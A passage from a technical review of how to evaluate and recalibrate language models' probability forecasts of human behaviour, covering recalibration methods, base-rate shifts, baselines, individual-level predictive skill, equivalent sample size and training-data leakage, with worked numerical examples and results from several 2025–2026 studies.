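The main reply to these objections is that a stated number needn't express a belief to be useful. A user can treat "70%" as a score, find out what share of people with that score vote, and use that share as the probability. Even without this correction, GPT-4o mini's stated numbers had a better Brier score than the regression in the census study.

People's own probabilities break the same rules, often more badly. For each pair of states in the election study, four combinations of winners were possible, so the probabilities of the four should have added up to 1. People's totals missed 1 by 1.25 on average and were typically more than 2. Asking people about the future can still be useful. In the Dutch births challenge, what people said about wanting children was among the best predictors available.

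The reply is convincing if the user has outcomes to test against and keeps the prompt fixed. It is weaker if the user changes the wording, because the new prompt produces a new score that needs its own test. A correction based only on the stated number also can't separate groups that received the same number. In the flood insurance figures, Llama gave 0.8 both to people 5 to 10 miles from the coast and to people more than 60 miles away, although the first group is almost twice as likely to buy.

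Numbers that each score well can still give wrong results when combined. The probability that someone changes jobs and moves should equal the probability that they change jobs times the probability that they move if they do. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested this kind of multiplication on Jev and Laya, two models that return probabilities for listed options instead of text. Each model sorted customer requests into 150 detailed categories, either directly or by multiplying the probability of a broad category by the probability of a detailed one within it. Multiplying lowered Jev's accuracy by 23 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21. A user couldn't have known in advance whether splitting up the question would help.

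### What coherence adds to calibration

A forecaster can check coherence before anyone knows the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar applied their test to stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. Someone forecasting births can check that the probability of a child by 2028 is no higher than that of a child by 2030. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the same rule on six events, each contained in the next, and counts a violation whenever a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one.

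Coherence also applies to each person, whereas calibration averages over many. Suppose 140 of 200 women vote. When asked whether each woman will vote, a model gives all of them 0.70. When asked whether each will abstain, it gives 0.10 to 100 women, of whom 10 abstain, and 0.50 to the other 100, of whom 50 abstain. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the two numbers add up to 0.80 for half of the women and 1.20 for the other half, rather than 1, so they aren't coherent for anyone. The mismatch shows that the model's answers to the second question contain information about individual women that its answers to the first do not.

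Improving calibration therefore needn't improve coherence. Matta and colleagues found that common interventions which lowered calibration error left the violations of probability rules unchanged.

However, a coherence test can be easy to pass. Matta and colleagues' model seldom broke the rules when it stated its confidence in answers to two-step questions, largely because nearly all the numbers were close to 1, and so were their products. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Li and colleagues describe a system that is also coherent, though it assigns 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to each label's negation, whatever the text. Forecaster A, which was calibrated but uninformative because it gave everyone a 0.15 probability of acting, is coherent too if it gives everyone a 0.85 probability of not acting.

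## Correcting the probabilities with human data

*Recalibration* uses people with known outcomes to fit a function from the model's score to the share of people who acted, then applies that function to everyone else's scores. The function needs only the model's output, so it works on token probabilities, stated probabilities and sampled frequencies, including those from closed models.

Forecaster B uses only two probabilities, so the function is a table with two rows. Of the 150 people given 0.99, 90 acted, so 0.99 becomes 0.60. Of the 850 given 0.01, 60 acted, so 0.01 becomes 0.0706. B's forecasts now match C's, and B's log loss falls from 0.561 to 0.318. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 stays at 0.60 because the same 150 people still have forecasts above the threshold.

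F1 can also fall after a good correction. If a forecaster gave 0.99 to the people in D's higher group and 0.01 to the rest, recalibration would turn its forecasts into D's. Since D's higher value is 0.40, F1 at a threshold of 0.5 would drop from 0.46 to 0. Anyone who reports F1 should therefore choose the threshold again after recalibrating.

The log loss of 0.318 is slightly too low, because it was measured on the same 1,000 people who supplied the two frequencies. On new people from the same population, errors in those frequencies would add about 0.001. With only 50 labelled people (people whose outcomes the tester knows), they would typically add about 0.02. In a sample that small, there is also about a 4% chance that none of the roughly 42 people with the lower score acts. The table would then replace their score of 0.01 with 0, and the log loss would become infinite as soon as a new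 person with that score acted. Testers therefore need to fit the function on one set of people and measure its log loss on another.

### Four functions to fit

If the scores take many values, the observed frequency of "yes" at each value is too noisy, so analysts assume something about the shape of the function that maps scores to corrected forecasts. In the table, p is the model's score and p′ is the corrected forecast.

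| Method | Formula | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | logit(p′) = logit(p) / T | 1 |
| Platt scaling | logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + c | 2 |
| Beta calibration | logit(p′) = a × ln p − b × ln(1 − p) + c | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | p′ = a step function of p that never decreases | depends on the data |

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends **temperature scaling** as the simplest, and often the most effective, method for neural networks. However, it can't move a forecast across 0.5. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that if every score is above 0.5 and fewer than half of the cases are yes, no temperature can calibrate the scores. In Shen's tests of stated confidence, Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of a set of science questions correctly. The best temperature lowered its ECE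 from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. Llama's flood insurance estimates have the same problem, since they were all at least 0.80 and the benchmark probabilities were all below 0.40.

**Platt scaling.** The extra number c can shift all the forecasts up or down. Platt scaling is the same regression that gives the calibration slope and intercept, and it turns B's forecasts into exactly C's, which temperature scaling can't do. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shows a similar difference on factual questions. Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.568 on one set, which fell to 0.302 with temperature scaling and 0.008 with Platt scaling. On another set, where the ECE started at only 0.176, the two methods did about equally well.

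Some programs use p instead of logit(p) on the right-hand side. That version can't leave correct forecasts unchanged, so it can make them worse. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, but didn't test language models. For yes/no outcomes, Platt scaling on log-odds was among the three best methods, while Platt scaling on probabilities made some forecasts worse.

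Beta calibration has two slope parameters, a and b, and is the same as Platt scaling when they are equal. Letting them differ allows a different correction at each end of the probability scale, which helps when a model's low probabilities are roughly right but its high ones are much too high. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested 21 kinds of conventional classifier. Beta calibration improved log loss in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in 50%. Both methods could worsen forecasts that were already good.

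**Isotonic regression** corrects the forecasts so that they never fall as the model's original forecasts rise. Suppose a model gives forecasts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 to four groups of 100 people, of whom 10, 20, 12 and 50 act. The share who act drops from 0.20 in the second group to 0.12 in the third, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a forecast of 32/200 = 0.16. The corrected forecasts are 0.10, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.50.

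Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls, but Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) warn in *Beta calibration* that it tends to fit noise in smaller datasets. It also merges different scores into one probability, which removes distinctions between people. In Shen's study, with up to 200 cases for fitting, it reduced an average of 20 distinct values to about 5. If nobody with the lowest scores acted, it gives those scores a probability of exactly 0. This may be why it slightly raised the average log loss in Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, even though it lowered the average Brier score by 3.7%.

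**How many people are needed.** For the first three methods, each fitted number adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss on new people, where n is the number of labelled people, if n is large and the formula has the right shape. With 200 people, this adds 0.0025 for temperature scaling, 0.005 for Platt scaling and 0.0075 for beta calibration, all tiny compared with B's possible improvement of 0.243. But at a base rate of 2%, only about four of the 200 people act, and one more or fewer would change the estimated base rate by a quarter. For a rare behaviour, the number of people who act is a better guide than n to whether the sample is large enough. Isotonic regression needs more data than the other methods, probably at least 1,000 people even for a common behaviour.

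### A comparison on labels for texts

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (May 2026) compared all four methods on language models, but for labelling texts rather than predicting behaviour. Models rated texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness, and the methods corrected the models' confidence that each rating was close enough to a human one. The researchers fitted each correction on 1,000 texts per dataset. The table shows averages over nine datasets for some of the models.

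| Model and type of confidence | Measure | Before | Temperature | Platt | Beta | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, stated | ECE | 0.403 | 0.251 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5-nano, stated | Brier | 0.376 | 0.258 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.162 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, stated | ECE | 0.517 | 0.225 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, stated | Brier | 0.493 | 0.250 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
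| Qwen2.5 7B, stated | ECE | 0.441 | 0.172 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, stated | Brier | 0.420 | 0.251 | 0.215 | 0.216 | 0.217 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, token | ECE | 0.194 | 0.183 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, token | Brier | 0.261 | 0.250 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.214 |

The study nevertheless favors temperature scaling, on the grounds that it preserves the forecasts' ranking while the other methods compress them into a narrow range near the base rate. The results don't support this preference. Platt scaling also preserves the ranking as long as a is positive, and temperature scaling has the worst Brier scores of the four methods. Its scores are all about 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for everyone. This is probably due to the limit that Shen proved, since the models were usually more than 50% confident but apparently right less than half the time. Platt scaling probably produces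 a narrow range because the original confidence did little to distinguish good ratings from bad ones.

The same study shows how uncorrected confidence can distort research. It used GPT-5-nano to rate the tone of sentences from US central bank minutes, then estimated how strongly the tone was related to inflation. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's labels. Keeping only the sentences with confidence above 90 lowered the coefficient further, to 0.026, although it should have improved the estimate.

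### The extra step for stated probabilities

Temperature scaling was designed for a network's logits, z. It divides them by T and converts them to probabilities with the *softmax* function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T).

A model that states probabilities gives no logits. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* notes that using the stated probabilities in place of the logits z in temperature scaling applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. With two possible answers and T = 1, a stated 1 becomes e/(1 + e) = 0.73, a stated 0 becomes 0.27, and 0.15 becomes 0.33, so an overconfident model looks underconfident. In one test on film reviews, the stated probabilities were too extreme, so T should have been above 1, but the fitted value was 0.31.

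A small T spreads the forecasts out again, but not fully. At T = 0.31, no forecast can be below 0.038, which is too high for most people if the base rate is 2%.

The remedy is to take the logarithm of each stated probability before dividing by T. For a yes/no question, this gives the formula in the earlier table, logit(p)/T. It also rescales answers that don't add up to 1, though stated zeros still need clipping. With this step, temperature scaling lowered the ECE on film reviews from 0.052 to 0.010 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.034 to 0.018 for Mixtral 8x7B. On a task with six emotions to choose from, it halved Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE but raised its log loss from 2.11 to 2.30. A correction should therefore be judged by a proper score as well as by ECE.

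### When the base rate changes

Suppose C's forecasts are correct in a town where 15% of people act, and a user wants to apply them in a town where 30% do. If the user knows the new rate but not who acted, Bayes' rule can supply a correction. Let s be a person's score and π the base rate. The odds that the person acts are

P(act | s) / P(not act | s) = [P(s | act) / P(s | not act)] × [π / (1 − π)].

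If the first fraction on the right is the same in both towns, only the last one changes. Taking logarithms gives

logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(new rate) − logit(old rate).

Here the shift is logit(0.30) − logit(0.15) = 0.887. C's 0.60 becomes 0.78, and its 0.0706 becomes 0.156. (Simply doubling the forecasts would turn 0.60 into 1.2.)

The formula assumes that the mix of scores is the same in both towns among people who act, and also among people who don't. This is reasonable for a survey that over-represents people who act. In the Dutch births challenge, the base rate was 22% in the survey's test group and 15% in the registers, so the formula would change a survey forecast of 0.50 to 0.38. The assumption is only approximate there, because people who left the panel may have differed from those who stayed.

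The assumption fails if the second town has a larger share of people who tend to act. Suppose 433 of every 1,000 people there belong to C's higher group, instead of 150, and each group acts at the same rate as before. The base rate is again 30%, but C's original forecasts are already correct, so the formula would make them wrong.

The user can distinguish these cases before seeing outcomes by checking what share of people get the higher score. That share will be about 23% if the formula's assumption holds and about 43% if only the mix of people has changed. If it is still 15%, similar people are behaving differently, perhaps because of a new law, and the user needs new outcomes to find out which forecasts to change.

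### Correcting predicted opinions

Human data can also correct forecasts of how a group's answers are distributed. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of correction with the common practice of describing the group in the prompt ("Imagine you are ..."). They used 15 models and 92 questions from three large surveys on science and health, American public opinion, and values around the world. They fitted a regression to convert the model's predicted share for each answer into the real share, then tested it on questions that were not used to fit it.

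The table shows how closely the forecasts matched the real distributions, averaged over five of the models and all three surveys. A perfect match scores 100.

| How the model gave the distribution | Plain prompt | Demographic prompt | Plain prompt, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 80.1 | 81.1 | 85.1 |
| Repeated answers | 64.0 | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Answers to reworded questions | 64.1 | 66.4 | 84.6 |

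Correction improved the match in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and method, by 16.3% on average. With one to ten examples, the result was often close to the best. But each example was a whole group's answers to one question, so even one could require data from many people.

Some of the improvement probably depended little on the models' knowledge. On the values survey, 9 of the 15 corrected results for plain prompts were exactly 80.3, even though they came from four different models. The regression was probably giving every answer the same share, whatever the model predicted. Comparing the corrected forecasts with an even split, or with the average human distribution, would show how much the models contributed.

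The correction also made the match worse for some groups. For stated percentages, the match fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand, where it was already good, but rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that a separate correction for each group might work better, but they didn't test this.

### Training the model itself

With more data, a developer can change the model instead of correcting its output. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train a model to state better probabilities by minimizing

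Σ q_i × (Y − i/100)²,

where q_i is the probability that the model writes i%, and Y is 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not. The expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the percentage closest to the true probability. After training on 2,000 questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average ECE over five sets of questions fell from 0.277 to 0.108, and its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.592 to 0.674. The gain in calibration was smaller for a Qwen model, whose ECE fell from 0.378 to 0.287. The same formula would work with Y as a person's behaviour, but Li and colleagues tested it only on the correctness of answers.

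Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 57,185 likes and dislikes and tested them on other users. For the larger model, the ECE (computed on confidence in the more likely answer) fell from 0.200 to 0.006, and the AUC rose from 0.587 to 0.825. Platt scaling could have fixed the calibration but not the ranking, so most of this improvement came from learning which comments people like. They didn't compare the result with that of a conventional text classifier trained on the same reactions, which might have learned much of this too.

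### Limits of recalibration

A function that always increases keeps people in the same order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged. In the census study, the models' forecasts barely distinguished people who had changed address from those who hadn't, so even a perfect correction would give nearly everyone a forecast close to the base rate. A function that decreases in places could improve the AUC, for instance if a model outputs 50% when it lacks relevant information and those people act less often than people given 30%. But Berta and colleagues note that no function of the score alone can add to the information in it.

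A correction may also fail on a task or population other than the one it was fitted on. In Shen's tests, the best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions. Shen also used the science questions to choose confidence thresholds meant to keep errors below 20%. On the misconception questions, all five models tested exceeded that limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. A correction fitted on votes may therefore not work for purchases, and one fitted on last year's buyers needs checking on this year's.

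If most of the forecasts fall on a few values, there is little to fit a correction to. B has only two values, which aren't enough to determine the three parameters of beta calibration. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* found that models mostly used the eleven values 0.0, 0.1, ..., 1.0 unless the prompt asked for more detail. Asking Claude 3 Sonnet for two decimals spread its forecasts out, but its ECE after correction was slightly worse (0.018 instead of 0.010).

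The human data used for the correction could also produce a forecast without the language model. Someone who only wants to know a group's average can use a method that Hullman and colleagues describe. It estimates the model's average error on people with known answers, then subtracts that error from the model's estimate for everyone. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested this kind of correction on estimates of how much an experimental treatment changes people's responses. Adding human data greatly improved the model's raw estimates, but the combined estimates were only slightly better than estimates from the same number of people alone.

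To forecast individual behaviour, a user who knows the yes/no outcomes for some people can fit a regression on facts such as age and past behaviour, then add the language model's forecast as another variable. If the forecast doesn't improve log loss on people not used to fit the regression, the user can leave the language model out.

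## Whether a good score shows knowledge of individuals

Adding a language model's forecast to a regression shows whether the forecast helps to predict one behaviour. Most published scores, however, cover many behaviours or survey questions at once. A model can do well on such a score if its forecasts match how common each behaviour is, even if they don't distinguish the people who do it from those who don't.

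Suppose a study follows 1,000 people for a year, and 90% of them see a doctor and 10% change jobs. A forecaster gives everyone a probability of 0.9 for seeing a doctor and 0.1 for changing jobs.

| Score | All 2,000 cases together | Each behaviour separately |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Log loss | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Log loss of the base rate | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Skill over the base rate | 53% | 0% |

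The pooled AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen yes case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no case, with ties counting half. The yes case has the higher forecast if it is about a doctor's visit and the no case is about changing jobs, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two forecasts tie with probability 0.18, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within either behaviour, all the forecasts tie and the AUC is 0.50. The log loss is the same in both columns, but a forecast of the pooled base rate, 50%, is easy to beat.

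A forecaster can score well on each person across many questions without knowing anything specific to that person, because it can rank common events, such as a doctor's visit, above less common ones, such as a job change. Ahn and colleagues correlated each of 1,567 people's survey answers with GPT-4.1's predictions across questions, and the average correlation was 0.35. Using other people's average answer to each question as the prediction gave 0.415.

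A tester can avoid the problem by computing the AUC within each question and averaging the results, and by measuring skill against each question's own base rate. The tester can also shuffle each question's forecasts among the people. If the score hardly changes, it didn't depend on who got which forecast. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that even the estimated effect of an experiment can stay the same after such a shuffle. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that models imitating specific people could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average.

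### A ladder of baselines

What a good score shows depends on which simpler forecasts it beats. The table lists five baselines, from least to most informed, with their scores on the two behaviours. For the fourth baseline, suppose that 50 of the 100 people who changed jobs last year change jobs this year, as do 50 of the other 900. Suppose also that 850 of the 900 people who saw a doctor last year see one this year, as do 50 of the other 100.

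| Baseline | Log loss | AUC, pooled | AUC within each behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip (0.5 for everyone) | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overall base rate | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Base rate per question | 0.325 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The person's last recorded behaviour | 0.262 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| A conventional model given the same facts | depends on the facts | depends on the facts | depends on the facts |

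The first two rows are equal only because the overall base rate is 50%. A model can beat both using only information about which behaviours are common. To beat the base rate for each question, it needs information about individuals. A model that also beats a forecast based on the person's last behaviour adds something to a record that many organizations already have. To beat a conventional model, such as a regression or boosted trees, it must get more out of the same facts than a standard method can learn from known outcomes.

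In the table, the fourth baseline forecasts each person's behaviour using the share of people with the same record last year who act. For example, the forecast is 0.50 for those who changed jobs last year and 0.056 for the rest. Predicting that everyone will repeat last year's behaviour would be right 90% of the time, no more often than giving everyone the more common answer, and its forecasts of 0 or 1 would have an infinite log loss.

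A model can score worse than the per-question base rate and still distinguish between individuals. Suppose a model sorts people into the same two groups as the fourth baseline, but gives the groups probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 for changing jobs, and 0.70 and 0.40 for seeing a doctor. Its AUC within each behaviour is still 0.72, but its log loss is 0.435, worse than the 0.325 from the base rates. The remedy is to recalibrate the model on each question and then compare again.

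The last three baselines also use outcomes that a language model may not have seen. No one knows the base rate for a question that nobody has answered yet, so a model that estimates it well can be useful even if it doesn't tell people apart.

Another comparison is to run the same model without the personal facts. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4, fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users, with and without the users' posts. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions. Without this comparison, a reasonable-looking prediction error could have been mistaken for evidence that the models knew something about each user.

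### How much models know about a person's own answers

Ahn and colleagues measured the difference between knowing a question and knowing a person. They split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If z is a person's answer, ẑ the model's prediction and m the average answer to the question, all on a scale from 0 to 100, their measure is

R² = [correlation between (z − m) and (ẑ − m)]²,

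computed over all pairs of a person and a question. Predicting the average for everyone leaves no deviations to correlate, so a model can raise this score only by telling people apart.

Ahn and colleagues used four public datasets. Twin-2K-500 contains about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. The "Megastudy" is a set of later studies with people from the same pool. ANES is the 2016 American election survey, and SocSci210 collects 210 social science experiments. Three of the four models were general-purpose and were given a description of the person. The fourth was a Qwen model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on 170 of the SocSci210 experiments. Ahn and colleagues tested it on the other 40.

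| Dataset | People | Questions | Model | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, average answer | Deviations explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 1,728 | 133 | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 2,057 | 49 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 4,256 | 4 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 55,751 | 556 | Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In all four datasets, using other participants' average answer as the prediction for each person was more accurate than the model's predictions for specific people. The numbers of people and questions refer to the last column, and the accuracy figures for Twin-2K-500 and SocSci210 cover more questions.

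The models' predictions did contain a little information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other people 10,000 times, R² fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. Part of the models' loss in accuracy came from errors in their averages, which were off by 8.6 points on a typical Megastudy question. These errors also lower R² somewhat. Subtracting the model's own average from its predictions, instead of the human average, raises the Megastudy R² to 5.7%.

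In Twin-2K-500, the survey with repeated questions, 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the averages was stable, so even a perfect forecaster would have an R² of only 61.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's 5.3% is about 9% of that. The person's own earlier answer is a much better guide. After subtracting the averages, the two answers have a correlation of 0.612, so predicting the second from the first gives an R² of 0.612² = 37%. This is below the 61.2% maximum because the earlier answer is also noisy.

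Of the 61.2 points in the stable part, 54.8 come from how a person responds to particular questions and only 6.4 from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. It did best at predicting whether people supported ten policies, where it recovered 13.4 points of the question-specific part, compared with 0.4 on 29 unrelated questions.

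In the Megastudy, R² was 0.10% with no description, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with each person's full record from earlier surveys. Other models given the full record (GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models) scored between 2.2% and 3.4%. Centaur, the model trained on psychological experiments, scored 0.2% with a summary of the person.

The records contain more information than the models used. A linear regression on them, trained on other people's answers to the same question, reached 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. The regression had the advantage of learning from those answers, but its results show that the language models' low scores weren't only due to a lack of detail in the descriptions. Claude Opus 5.5's gain from interviews in Park and colleagues' study suggests that newer models may do better, though that study didn't subtract the question averages.

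Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on human answers raised the typical spread of its predictions in the Megastudy from 63% to 93% of the spread in people's answers. But the question-specific part that the model recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7, and in Twin-2K-500 it fell from 5.7 points to 0.5. Anyone who checked only the spread would have counted the Megastudy result as an improvement.

The main analysis covers only ordered scales, such as ratings from 1 to 7, so its percentages can't be applied directly to buying or voting, but its method can. For a yes/no outcome, the average answer is the base rate, and each person's deviation from it is 1 minus the base rate if they act and the negative of the base rate if they don't. If forecasts of a single behaviour are calibrated, R² equals their Brier skill over the base rate. Forecaster C therefore has an R² of 28%.

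### Ceilings when people act more than once

A retest can also give a ceiling for yes/no behaviour that people repeat. Suppose each person has a fixed probability of acting, and acting once doesn't change it. If π is the base rate, the variance of these probabilities is the share of people who act both times minus π². Dividing by π(1 − π) gives the highest possible Brier skill:

ceiling = (share who act both times − π²) / (π(1 − π)).

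If 15% of people act each year and 40% of those act again the next year, then 6% act in both years and the ceiling is (0.06 − 0.0225)/0.1275 = 29%. C's skill of 28% would be close to that ceiling, even though 40% of the people C rated likely to act didn't.

The assumption that one outcome doesn't change the chance of the next often fails. Someone who buys a car this year is less likely to buy another next year, which makes the estimated ceiling too low. People who are asked a survey question twice may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the estimate too high. Having a child also changes the chance of having another, so Sivak and colleagues had to use a simulation to estimate the ceiling for births.

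Some studies divide a model's accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. This ratio can be high even when predictions aren't tailored to individuals. Hullman and colleagues describe two studies that reported ratios of 85% and 88%. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation from the second, which used the Twin-2K-500 dataset, the model reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, but predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%. A more informative scale sets the accuracy of the average answer at 0 and that of the person's own retest at 100. The model scores −48 on this scale, because its accuracy was 72.65, compared with 75.56 for the average answer and 81.63 for the retest.

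These omissions are common. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using language models in place of people. Only six compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have predicted those answers.

### How many people a model is worth

A conventional model trained on a million outcomes will often beat a language model that has seen none, which says little about whether the language model is useful to someone with 50. Gao and colleagues therefore ask how many outcomes the conventional model needs to catch up. If e(N) is its expected error after training on N people, and e(LLM) is the language model's error, the *equivalent sample size* is

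N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM).

To estimate e(N), they divide the data into blocks of N people, train on each block in turn, test on everyone else, and average the errors. They increase N until they can no longer conclude that the language model is better. This gives a lower bound on N* with 95% confidence.

They tested GPT-4 on the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US household survey. They gave the model descriptions like that of the Tennessee man, and it output a category. The two conventional methods were a logistic regression with a penalty for complexity and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

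| Outcome | GPT-4's share of wrong answers | N* against regression | N* against random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns home | 24% | at least 676 | at least 590 |
| Drinks alcohol | 40% | at least 59 | at least 41 |
| Smokes | 23% | at least 1 | at least 1 |

For homeownership, a researcher would need data on hundreds of people to match GPT-4's answers. For smoking, the study can't rule out that one person's data would be enough. An algorithm trained on one person can only predict that person's behaviour for everyone, but it will usually be right if few people smoke. If a share s of people smoke, its expected error is 2s(1 − s), which is 22.6% when s is 13%. Always answering no would have an error of only 13%. So GPT-4 probably said yes to too many non-smokers, but its error rate doesn't show whether it could rank people by their chance of smoking.

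A large N* doesn't prove knowledge about individuals either. Suppose ten facts about each person can lower the log loss by 0.02 compared with the base rate. A logistic regression that uses these facts has 11 parameters, and when it is fitted to N people, each parameter adds about 1/(2N) to its expected loss. It matches the base rate's loss when 11/(2N) = 0.02, or N = 275. A language model that gave everyone exactly the right base rate would therefore have an N* of 275 without distinguishing between people. This number gets larger as the facts become less predictive. A study that reports N* should also report it for the base rate alone.

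(This is not the respondent count in Bang and colleagues' study, which concerned forecasts for groups.)

### Household decisions

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison with the upper baselines. It tested 13 language models on 32 prediction tasks drawn from six US household surveys, with up to 200 cases per task. Each prompt described a household's demographics, its recent history and the state of the economy. One baseline, "no change", repeats the household's last recorded value. The other is XGBoost, the boosted-tree method from the census study, trained separately on each task with the same information.

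Nine tasks have categorical outcomes, such as whether a renter will own a home by the next survey, whether someone aged 50 to 75 will retire within a year, and whether an unemployed person will have a job next month. The score is macro F1, averaged over the nine tasks.

| Forecaster | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.432 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.413 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.406 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.399 |
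| Qwen3.5-4B (the lowest-ranked model overall) | 0.346 |
| No change | 0.315 |

Fable 5.1 came close to XGBoost without training on any of the tasks, and the intervals around the two scores overlap. XGBoost had a clearer lead on the 18 tasks with numeric outcomes, such as spending. Its error was 19% lower than the no-change forecast's, while Fable 5.1's was 12% lower.

The models' lead over the no-change forecast in the table is weaker evidence of knowledge about individuals than it looks. In at least four of the nine tasks, everyone starts in the same state, such as unemployed or renting, so the no-change forecast is the same for everyone. Macro F1 heavily penalizes giving everyone the same answer. If 10% of renters buy a home, predicting that nobody will gives a macro F1 of 0.47, while choosing 10% of them at random gives 0.50. So a model can beat the no-change forecast just by predicting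 some changes, whether or not it picks the right people.

The leading models predicted too few changes. About half of the unemployed people were still unemployed a month later, but Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted this for 94% to 100% of them. GPT-6 Astra gave everyone the same answer on five of the nine tasks, so its answers on those tasks contain no information about individuals. Its probabilities might have contained some, but the benchmark did not ask for them.

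XGBoost's score may also understate what the facts can predict, because it too chose the most probable category instead of using a threshold tuned for F1. *HouseholdBench* therefore shows that the best models are close to a conventional method at choosing categories, but it doesn't show how well either ranks people.

In five other tasks, the outcome was a probability that people had stated, such as their chance of moving within a year. No language model beat the no-change forecast on these tasks. On four of the five, 27% of the answers exactly repeated the person's previous answer.

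Fine-tuning helped here, unlike in the data that Ahn and colleagues used. After training on about 100,000 survey answers, Qwen3.5-4B's macro F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.45 on six tasks included in the training and from 0.25 to 0.33 on three that weren't. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because macro F1 can improve when a model learns how often each answer occurs, and Ahn and colleagues' measure removes the effect of those frequencies.

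### Outcomes seen in training

A language model may have been trained on the answers to the test. Many surveys' records are public, and a model that has memorized them would appear to understand people. Hullman and colleagues list memorization among the reasons success on past studies may not carry over to new ones.

Results on SocSci210 show how much a model's score can rise when it has been trained on the answers. One version of the fine-tuned Qwen model had an R² of 7.57% on the 170 studies used to train it and 0.73% on the other 40. GPT-4o mini, which had no such training, scored 1.50% on the training studies and 1.77% on the others, so the training studies weren't easier.

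The usual safeguard is to test on data released after the model's training cutoff. Gao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 with a cutoff of April 2023, and they date the release of their survey wave to October 2024. (Huang and colleagues date the same wave to June 2023, which is also after the cutoff.) The release date matters more than the date of the behaviour, because a model can't have been trained on records that weren't yet public.

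Huang and colleagues scored the models separately on all data released after February 16, 2026, and found no systematic drop. Fable 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026, so they tested it on 454 cases from nine tasks released from July onwards, and again found no clear drop. About 50 cases per task is enough to rule out wholesale memorization, but not a small advantage from leakage. Testers should also score the baselines on both periods. If the later period is harder to predict, a baseline such as XGBoost will get worse too, and a drop in the language model's score wouldn't point to leakage.

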